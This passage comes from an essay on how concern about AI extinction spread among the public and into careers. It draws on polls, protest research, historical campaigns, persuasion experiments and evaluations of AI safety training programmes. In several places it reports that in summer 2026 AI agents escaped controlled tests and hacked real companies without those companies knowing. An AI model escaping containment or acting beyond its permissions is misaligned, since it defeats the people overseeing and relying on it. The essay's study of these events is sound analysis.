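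Some people may not really hold the belief. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same questions several times over four years. On some questions, many people's answers changed back and forth almost as if they were choosing at random. Converse concluded that these people had no settled opinion and made one up when asked. Later researchers blamed vague questions for part of the inconsistency. Most people have rarely discussed extinction from AI, so some of the 27% may have answered in the same way.

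If people have no way to vote on the issue, a candidate who offers one could win support quickly, but if they barely hold the belief, there is less support to win. The Argument's figures don't show which explanation is right, but asking the same people again a few months later would help.

### Could a crisis change this?

Jain thinks the low priority could be misleading. He compares AI with abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 gave little idea of how much the decision would hurt Republicans. People disliked the idea of overturning *Roe*, but they reacted much more strongly once it had happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI matter to voters in the same way.

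Data centres are a small example of the change he describes. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, says AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". People who had thought little about AI companies started to care when one wanted to build next to them.

The abortion comparison is less encouraging than it looks, though. By 2022 the two parties had disagreed about abortion for decades, so angry voters knew which one to punish, and both sides had large organisations with members, money and lawyers. After an AI disaster, voters might blame the company, the government, China or whoever had used the system, and politicians of both parties could promise to be tougher. AI might also soon drop back down the public's list of worries, as pandemics did after COVID-19.

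A crisis could still matter a great deal in the short time before attention moves on, especially if legislators already have a bill they can pass. But waiting for a crisis is a poor plan when the risk is extinction, because the disaster that convinces people might leave no survivors.

### From sympathy to a demonstration

Unlike voting, protesting is not something most people would do anyway, and sociologists have studied how people go from agreeing with a cause to turning up for it. In 1983, while the Dutch government was considering whether to accept American cruise missiles, peace groups called a demonstration in The Hague for 29 October. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed a sample of people in a community near Amsterdam before and after the event, and published the results in 1987 in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers*.

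They divided participation into four stages. A person has to sympathise with the cause, hear from the campaign, decide to go, and then overcome whatever gets in the way on the day.

| Stage | Share of everyone interviewed | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathised with the cause | 74% | |
| The campaign had reached them | 59% | 80% |
| Intended to go | 10% | 17% |
| Went | 4% | 40% |

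The campaign was very good at reaching sympathisers, but five out of six of those it reached did not intend to go to the demonstration. More than half of the people who did intend to go stayed at home. Klandermans and Oegema interviewed only a little over a hundred people, so the 4% who went were a handful of individuals. But national turnout was also about 4%, based on the organisers' count of about 550,000 demonstrators in a country of 14 million.

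One of the largest demonstrations in Dutch history drew four per cent of the population, a far larger share than AI campaigners have mobilised. The 9% of British adults who named AI in Rethink Priorities' survey on extinction amount to nearly five million people. If they had joined PauseAI's London march in November 2026 at the same rate as sympathisers joined the Dutch demonstration, about 260,000 would have come, but the highest reported attendance was about 1,000.

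The comparison is unfair to PauseAI in several ways. Naming AI in a survey does not mean supporting a pause. The Dutch movement had churches, trade unions and hundreds of local groups, and it was protesting against a specific decision the government had not yet made. But these differences also suggest what the British campaign lacks. Only about one in 5,000 of the people who are afraid turns up, so a shortage of frightened people cannot be the main reason attendance is low.

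#### Why some volunteers went to Mississippi

Doug McAdam studied people who had already done much more than sympathise with a cause. For the 1964 Freedom Summer project, civil rights organisations recruited volunteers, most of them white students from northern universities, to register Black voters and teach in Mississippi. The work was dangerous, and members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers just as the project was starting.

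The volunteers had filled in long application forms, which McAdam found in archives two decades later. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), he compared 720 people who went with 239 who withdrew after being accepted. In their applications, the two groups expressed much the same values and believed in the cause as strongly as each other.

Participants belonged to more organisations than those who withdrew, had done more civil rights work and, above all, had closer ties to other people who were going. A student whose friends are all travelling to Mississippi will find it harder to back out and will be less frightened of going.

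McAdam could not show that friendship caused people to go, because the most determined applicants may also have made more friends in the movement. Everyone he studied had applied, which someone who opposed civil rights would not have done, so his findings concern the last step to participation and do not show that beliefs are unimportant earlier on.

AI campaigns rarely require anything like that much courage. Attending a march takes an afternoon, and a job in AI safety can pay very well. Social ties may matter less when the risk is lower, though a career change is still a big decision that most people would want to discuss with someone who has made it. If McAdam's result applies even partly to AI campaigns, worried people who know one another will do more than the same number of strangers who have read the same article.

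### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze won over most of the public. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people rallied in New York. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, and around 70% of Americans supported one in polls.

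The House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected the freeze later that year. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. If 70% of voters wanted a freeze and 59% chose Reagan, at least 29% did both, about half of his voters. These voters resemble the Republicans who opposed data centres in 2026 and voted Republican anyway. By 1987 the campaign had merged with another peace organisation.

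Attention to the nuclear freeze campaign and participation in it collapsed, although public support did not. Reagan proposed a missile defence system, softened his language and returned to arms talks, which made the danger seem less urgent. The political scientist David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that politicians had also taken up the freeze and diluted it until it no longer threatened existing policy. People building a coalition around AI will probably recognise this problem.

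Others think the campaign achieved more than it seemed to. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the antinuclear movement with pushing Reagan towards negotiation, and the treaty Reagan signed in 1987 eliminated the kind of missile the Dutch had marched against. Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as Soviet leader in 1985 explains the treaty at least as well. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the movement may have made Reagan readier to accept what Gorbachev offered.

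The nuclear freeze campaign is an imperfect guide to AI. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Two governments controlled nearly all the weapons and could have stopped making them, whereas private companies in several countries develop AI and expect to make money from it. Few Americans had any personal use for another warhead, but many now use AI at work. These differences mostly make the AI campaigners' task harder. It helps them that much of the anger at AI is about things that have already happened, such as higher electricity bills, because that anger may not fade as quickly when politicians sound reassuring.

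### From opinion to law

Several laws have followed the rise in concern. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Both laws cover disasters far smaller than extinction as well as the most serious dangers.

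The timing of AI laws does not by itself show that public opinion caused them. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill passed by California's legislature, even though its supporters had polls showing that most Californians agreed with them. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. The new bill required less of the companies, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it the next year. Californians' views had not changed much in that time, so the change in the bill better explains why he signed one and not the other. Public support may still have made it awkward for him to veto both.

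The clearest response in Washington to public concern about AI was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which did not address existential risk. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Act passed almost unanimously, addressed a harm with identifiable victims and required little of AI developers. The Senate's rejection of a ban on state AI laws that summer was also in line with public opinion. But in December Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage such laws, despite the public's support for regulation. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence has not become law.

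Research on other subjects gives mixed evidence on whether public opinion changes policy. In 1983 Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied large shifts in American opinion over more than four decades and found that when policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. But in 2014 Martin Gilens and Page found, across 1,779 policy questions, that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect after accounting for the preferences of wealthy people and organised interests. Critics replied that average and wealthy Americans agree on most questions, which makes their influence difficult to separate. On AI, some of the best-funded interests want lighter regulation than most of the public does, so the more encouraging 1983 result may not apply.

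Politicians have responded most visibly on data centres. Shortly before the midterms, congressional Republicans proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have kept consumers from paying for the electricity upgrades that data centres need. Husted sponsored the bill, which failed. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, thought public resistance had made Abbott and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania more sceptical of data centres, though he said he had not seen their private polls.

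Local voters sometimes made the decision themselves. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but in November about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning.

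## What spread the concern

Movement organisations may have helped to produce public concern about AI, but there are several other possible causes. Many people now use AI products every week, the heads of AI companies have warned about their own technology, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents escaped their tests and hacked real companies. Each possible cause should produce a different pattern in the polls.

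| Possible cause | When concern should rise | Who should become more worried |
|---|---|---|
| People's own experience of AI products | Gradually, as use spreads | Frequent users |
| Warnings from company leaders and researchers | Soon after a prominent warning, perhaps fading later | People who heard the warning and trust the speaker |
| News of incidents | Soon after an incident, and mostly about that kind of harm | People who follow the news, whatever their politics |
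| Deliberate campaigning | During a campaign, even without other news | People the campaign reached |

The causes can also work together. Someone who has watched a chatbot do half her job may find a scientist's warning easier to believe.

### Does using AI make people afraid of it?

In April 2023, Americans who often used AI worried more about it causing human extinction than those who never used it. But younger people also worried more, and they probably used AI more, so age may explain much of the gap. YouGov found that people who never used AI were also less worried about some other causes of extinction, which inexperience with chatbots can hardly explain.

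Concern also rises with self-reported knowledge of AI. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 in which 36% of Americans, and 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, were concerned that AI would end the human race. But when YouGov asked about extinction caused by any technology, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, barely more than the 41% of all Americans. Most of these workers had presumably never built an AI system, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI increases concern.

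People who use AI also tend to view it more favourably. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% expected a negative one. Among all Americans, 26% expected a positive effect and 47% a negative one. So experience with AI is probably not the main cause of the fear, although a person can find a chatbot useful and still fear what its successors might do.

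In the same poll, concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. The shares of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, declining creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five points over the same period. A warning about extinction should have increased fear of extinction much more than fear of deepfakes, so something was probably making people warier of AI in general. Fear of unemployment is an unlikely cause, because only 31% of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48% the previous August.

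### Events and repeated polls

The table compares the nearest available readings before and after five events. Some of the readings are many months from the event.

| Event | What the poll measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Naming AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction | None | 7%, December 2022 |
| Open letter calling for a pause, March 2023 | The same | 7%, December 2022 | 12%, April 2023 |
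| One-sentence statement on extinction, May 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46%, April 2023 | 43%, November 2023 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Naming AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction | 15%, April 2024 | 24%, December 2025 |
| Warnings by AI company researchers, September 2026 | Belief that AI is having a negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

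ChatGPT may have mattered more than anything else on the list, but the Existential Risk Observatory ran its first survey just after the release, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. The increase by April 2023 could be due to ChatGPT, the open letter, or the more capable GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March.

The 2023 statement is more revealing. Few warnings about AI have had more distinguished signatories, yet concern was no higher when YouGov (2023) repeated its question in November. It then seems to have fallen. A survey reported by MarketingProfs, which used almost the same wording a year later, put concern at 36%, and YouGov's own figure was 37% the following March. The statement may have raised concern for a few weeks in the summer of 2023, or prevented a larger fall, but these figures give little reason to expect one prominent warning to change public opinion permanently.

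Concern was back to 43% by June 2025, three months before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book, so the book cannot have caused that recovery. The share of Americans who chose AI from YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction also fell between August and September 2025, the month of publication. The Observatory recorded a large rise by December, but its previous survey was 20 months earlier, and the book had been on sale for only the last three of those months.

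### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon announced his resignation on social media on Monday 7 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were racing to be first because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

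Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two senior people still at Anthropic publicly supported much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) also reports the resignation and Hubinger's estimate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* dates the researchers' warnings to the Tuesday and describes them as having shaken the world.

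The news in September was that employees were giving the estimate publicly about their own company. Similar estimates had been available for years. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Dario Amodei had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25%, and Geoffrey Hinton had said 10–20%, while calling any such number "a wild guess".

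Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was three points higher than in August, and the highest since they began asking in March. Each poll had a margin of error of three points, so a rise of that size could easily be chance. Most respondents (69%) had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, so lack of attention does not explain why the change was so small.

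Quinnipiac's poll at the end of the month is consistent with this. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. But neither this question nor the Reuters one mentioned extinction, and people can become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about AI in daily life. After the warnings, Quinnipiac and Politico did ask about humanity's survival, but they reported no earlier answers to the same questions, so the large majorities they found may have existed before Coxon resigned.

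Concern spread even though most of the public distrusted the industry's leaders. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but Landymore reports that only 26% in Politico's poll dismissed the leaders' warnings as a marketing stunt. These findings can both be true because people may believe a warning that seems to go against the speaker's interests even if they otherwise distrust the speaker. Distrust had also been growing. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and the share who felt they did not know enough to answer fell by eight points.

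### Why timing cannot prove the cause

Even a large jump in September would not have shown that the researchers caused it, because a poll taken late that month measures the combined effect of several events. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company without either company knowing at first. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for a joint slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

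Some of these events also caused others. Marks cited the hacks in his warning, so the public may have learned of them partly through the researchers. Growing public worry may also have encouraged employees to speak and editors to put them on the front page, which would make concern both a cause and a result of the warnings.

A better comparison would use a survey that was already under way when the news broke. Researchers could compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after, when little else had changed. They would still need to check that the two groups were alike, and ask again weeks later to see whether any effect lasted.

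The difference between liberals and conservatives is more informative than the dates. Both groups could use the same chatbots and read about the same incidents, but YouGov found a large increase in concern about extinction only among liberals. If experience and incidents alone had spread the concern, they would probably have affected both groups. Warnings can explain the difference if liberals were more willing to believe the people giving them, as Engagious found in its message tests. But conservatives may have followed different news, or the incidents may have alarmed them while Donald Trump's dismissals reassured them.

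Incidents may also have spread the concern. The Existential Risk Observatory guessed that the summer's rogue AI systems contributed to the ten-point rise in its latest survey. That is a sensible guess, because news reports about an AI agent breaking out of a test make the theoretical argument about losing control much easier to picture.

Campaigns have reached too few people directly to explain a change of that size. Ten per cent of American adults is about 27 million people. The two most popular videos that ControlAI is known to have paid for had about 3.4 million views between them. Even if each view had come from a different American adult who started to name AI as a result, the national figure would have risen by little more than one point. Campaigners also appear in newspapers and on television, so their total reach is larger, but that part of their reach is hard to separate from the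 rest of the news.

### Can a message make people afraid of extinction?

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because the researcher decides who receives a message. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, such as bias, or its benefits.

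The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried respondents much more in any case. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from the damage AI already does. It is weaker evidence about legislators and journalists, who have to divide limited working time between issues. A committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for discrimination.

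The Observatory reached a similar result about persuasion in 2023. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Alexia Georgiadis questioned American and Dutch respondents before and after showing them news articles or videos about the risk. The material raised awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction, but some participants may have named AI the second time because they could easily guess what interested the researchers. In other studies, the Observatory found that people who were aware of the risk, and some who were not, often supported strong measures such as a government-mandated pause.

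#### An evening at Harvard

A longer conversation might persuade people more than a headline. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous survey the audience took at the start and end.

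About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
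| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone who completed both | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so this was a shift of only one range.

The newcomers changed most, as one would expect of people hearing an argument for the first time, but there were only 15 of them, so the 60% is nine people. Two experts lowered their estimates, which is far too few to show that knowledge makes people sceptical. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only at the end of the evening, after an hour of discussion that could have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

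The audience was unusual in that 93% already agreed, before Soares spoke, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. No comparison group heard a different talk, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from Soares's argument and how much from social pressure in a room full of people taking it seriously. Soares was also one of the two researchers, which gave him an interest in the result.

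#### The case for concrete harms

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies and tries to influence public opinion on AI, advises campaigners to talk about issues other than existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by the foundation's staff and their co-authors, reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

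They offer three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing them. People also underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress seems unrealistic. And they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives, which is easier with a child's chatbot than with a superintelligence.

The argument about death is the least convincing. It draws on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people cling to their existing views. In 2022 a team across 21 laboratories reported that it could not reproduce one of the theory's classic findings. The theory also fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people became more concerned after reading about catastrophe, even though they had not chosen to read about it.

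The point about personal relevance is stronger. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letter, the 2023 statement and the international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Searching takes little effort, but more than agreeing with a pollster.

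The foundation's five-country survey also supports a focus on everyday life. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes were especially concerned about its negative effects. Trippenbach and colleagues hope to reach these groups through worries they already have, then turn the resulting pressure into support for rules that also reduce the largest risks.

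They discuss an awkward exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion despite its frightening and apparently remote subject. They argue that it did so because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. This is plausible, but it means the case against extinction messages could weaken as people experience AI systems escaping control. They wrote in November 2025, before the hacks of the following summer.

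#### Persuasion and action

The studies conflict less than they appear to. Hoes and Gilardi, the Observatory and the Harvard survey all measured whether people became more worried about extinction, while Seismic studied which subjects might lead people to act. Many voters expected extinction but ranked other issues higher, which suggests that a message can worry people without leading them to act. The real disagreement is over whether the public will reject messages about extinction, and on that question the experiments support the campaigners who talk about it openly.

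None of these results shows that a message led people to protest, donate or change careers. The Harvard audience gave its second answers the same evening, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants answered soon after reading the headlines. A message's "potential" to mobilise is a prediction about behaviour, and people are often wrong about what they will do. The fall in YouGov's figures after 2023 also gives reason to doubt that a change measured within an hour will last a year. Researchers could learn much more by contacting the same people several months later and offering them a real chance to act, such as writing to a legislator.

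### The indirect route

Campaigners' own audiences may be a poor measure of their influence, because other people spread their arguments more widely. The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement, but newspapers reported it because of who had signed. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic, and his estimate in September 2026 reached a far larger audience than the institute could have reached when it employed him.

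An organisation deserves credit by this route only if it changed what the experts said or how many people heard them, and the experts then changed public opinion. Uncertainty about each step compounds. Nobody has measured either effect, but if expert warnings caused half of the rise in concern, and organisations were responsible for a fifth of the warnings' effect, the organisations would have caused a tenth of the rise.

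The best-known experts provide mixed evidence. Hinton became alarmed after a long career in AI, and said in 2023 that recent progress had made him expect powerful AI much sooner. He resigned from Google and began giving interviews weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so the centre probably did not cause his concern, though it gave him another platform. Altman is a better example of influence. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had read on it.

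Influence of that kind is weak evidence of what the organisations add today. Bostrom has already written the book, and its influence on Altman would remain if every student group closed tomorrow. The organisations' present value depends on whether they still produce people who will give the next warning, and whether those people would have given it anyway.

Researchers could investigate this by asking the July letter's 1,300 signatories, and a sample of colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign, where they first met the argument and which courses, fellowships or groups they had attended. The indirect route would look weak if the signatories were no more likely to have had contact with movement organisations, and stronger if they were much more likely, although people who were already worried may have sought out both the course and the letter.

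Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would partly control for prior concern, as it would for biosecurity fellowships, because both groups should have been about equally worried when they applied. If the fellows later spoke publicly about extinction much more often than the other applicants, the fellowship probably made a difference. Dated emails and early drafts could show whether an organiser persuaded an expert to speak or merely added the expert's name to a list. To connect any of this to public concern, researchers would still need polls taken just before and just after the warnings, with the same question about extinction in both.

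## How people enter the work and what organisations change

Coefficient Giving's staff surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023 to find out what had shaped their careers, partly to judge the effect of the foundation's grants. Bergal reports results from the 2023 survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

### What 329 people named

All 329 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. Some worked for AI companies, some for research, policy or field-building organisations, and others were promising people near the start of their careers. They answered an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their career path, so they could write "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Sixty per cent named at least one organisation or programme that Bergal's team was funding.

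| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online course | 5 | 2% |

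MATS and BlueDot would probably rank much higher today, because the answers mainly reflect people's experiences between 2020 and 2022, when both programmes were new. The 25% for university groups mainly reflects the same period, so it is a poor guide to what a student group achieves now.

Yudkowsky's writing did almost as well as all the effective altruism conferences combined. A funder can't commission another writer like him, but his essays will keep reaching people whether or not anyone funds an organisation to promote them.

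Bergal acknowledges several weaknesses in the survey. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure, which could make those organisations look more influential than they are. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's own projects to mind. She says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

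No correction to the survey can account for people who never entered the field. Suppose a student group leads five members into AI safety but puts off ten others who would otherwise have entered. The five name the group in the survey, but the ten never receive it, so the group looks successful even though the field has five fewer people than it would have had without it.

### Being named and making a difference

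Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that one of the foundation's grants and a fellowship at GovAI had been very important to his career. He also thought he would probably have entered AI governance without them, only more slowly. He could truthfully have named both in the survey, but it would be wrong to credit them with creating his career.

Credit is also hard to divide. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, lists seven influences on his own path, including a university group, a workshop, a reading group and a book. Such a list doesn't show whether he needed all seven or whether any one would have been enough. If he needed all seven, each could claim his whole career, and adding up their claims would count that career seven times. If any one would have been enough, removing a single influence would have changed nothing, even though removing all seven would have changed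 his path.

The survey could also miss some influence, because a respondent who wrote "a friend" may have had a friend who came through a student group. Rachel Weinberg, founder of The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about AI, says friends got her into effective altruism at school, but how those friends got into it is unknown.

### What changed for nine people

Bergal also asked nine people how they came to do work she considers valuable. She chose them herself and says they are not a fair sample. Two of them work at Coefficient Giving, and Kidd runs one of its largest grantees. Their stories are still useful because they describe what an organisation did for them.

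Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, had the clearest change of direction. At Cambridge he expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". An adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could try the work without being certain about it, and put him in touch with people doing it. He already knew some of them but had not taken the initiative to write to them. After graduating he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but spent a year on AI safety internships instead.

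For others, organisations mainly sped things up or gave them confidence. Catherine Brewer thinks her friends in Oxford's effective altruism group made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, says the students who ran Harvard's AI safety group kept reminding him to apply for things and seemed to believe in him. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI, was encouraged by a call with MacAskill and by a workshop so expensive per person that he concluded the organisers really wanted him.

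Money mattered most clearly for Marius Hobbhahn. He had wanted to work on AI safety since someone handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, but he worried about giving up a stable career. A personal grant meant he had "no excuse anymore". He then joined MATS, where he developed a research plan and met colleagues. He says Apollo Research, which he now runs, would not exist without MATS.

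Chance meetings helped shape two careers. Max Nadeau met someone at a small retreat who offered him a job teaching at a machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to spend three days in the San Francisco area but stayed for six weeks. Adam Kaufman thinks he owes his job at Redwood Research partly to a conversation in a hot tub with its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris.

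Nadeau and Kaufman had both thought about very powerful AI before they reached university, but Nadeau didn't know that anyone worked on making it go well, and Kaufman didn't expect to see it in his lifetime. They needed colleagues and an opportunity to do the work more than they needed persuading. Ties to other volunteers similarly distinguished the people who went to Mississippi in 1964. Other people who entered AI safety did need persuading. Floyd left his expensive workshop convinced that AI safety was a big deal, and Kidd says Ord's book *The Precipice* convinced him to work on it.

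### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact's staff have tried to distinguish people who entered the field because of their AI alignment course from those who would have entered it anyway. *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that they offered places to 342 of 450 applicants in 2022. In 2024 they searched for those people online, surveyed them, and compared what they were doing with the plans in their original applications.

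| Position at the time of application | Working roughly full time on AI safety by 2024 |
|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety | 18 |
| Wanted to, but had not started | 85 |
| Expressed no interest in such a career | 20 |
| Total | 123 |

Of the 342 people offered a place on BlueDot's course, 36% work in AI safety. BlueDot's staff credit the course with bringing in the 20 who had shown no interest beforehand, who are 16% of those working in the field and 6% of everyone offered a place. In one passage they say only that "most of the 20" would not be in AI safety otherwise, so the number could be as low as 11, or 3% of those offered a place.

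The original applications are better evidence than people's memories of their old plans, which tend to adjust to what happened later. But a plan is an imperfect guide to what someone would have done. Some of the 85 might have drifted into other work without the course, in which case 20 is too low. It could also be too high, because people applied at the start of 2022 and ChatGPT came out that November. This gave anyone studying machine learning a new reason to think about AI safety, whether or not they took the course.

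BlueDot did not reliably record attendance in 2022 either. The 342 are people who received an offer, and a few of the 123 may never have turned up.

Even at the low estimate, the course could be good value. BlueDot puts the cost at about £440 a student, or roughly £150,000 in total. That works out at £7,500 for each additional person in the field if there were 20, and about £14,000 if there were 11. Either sum is small compared with a year's salary, though it leaves out the time that more than three hundred students spent on the course.

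Helping the other 85 enter sooner may also have been worth a lot, depending on how long people have left to do the work. If the course saved each of them six months (an invented figure), it added about 43 years of work. Twenty extra people who each work for 30 years would add 600 years, about 14 times as much. But if AI takes over the research after three years, those 20 people would add only 60 years, and the 43 years gained by starting sooner would be more than two-thirds of that.

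These figures also provide a check on the assumption by 80,000 Hours staff that BlueDot's courses made each of nearly 1,000 people now in the field 10% more likely to join it. If BlueDot's 16% held for all of them, BlueDot would deserve credit for about 160 careers instead of 100. But the 16% comes from a year when hardly anyone had heard of the subject. A course probably converts a smaller share of people who have already read about rogue AI agents in the news.

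### What the programmes publish now

Programmes have since grown much faster than the evidence about them. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examines what 17 of them publish about their results. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no connection to any of the programmes.

| What the programme publishes | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
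| Any comparison with similar people who did not take part | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before the programme ran | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |

BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, now says that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters found no definition of such a role and no explanation of how BlueDot counted them, so BlueDot's older, more modest analysis is more informative. LASR Labs, another research programme, says that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but it makes this claim only in posts meant to attract applicants.

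AI Safety Camp, which runs on at most $300,000 a year, was the only programme that commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it. The assessors warned that its participants were already interested in AI safety and might have entered the field without the camp. Kidd replied that the camp had an incentive to pay for an assessment because it was struggling to raise money. He is probably right, but this reflects poorly on the richer programmes, since it implies that they did without an assessment because they didn't need one to raise money.

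MATS publishes more about its outcomes than most programmes. In a 2024 survey of its alumni, 78% of respondents said that a piece of their research "possibly" or "probably" would not have appeared without the programme. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a weak claim. Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30% would have taken part without pay. People that keen might well have entered the work without the programme.

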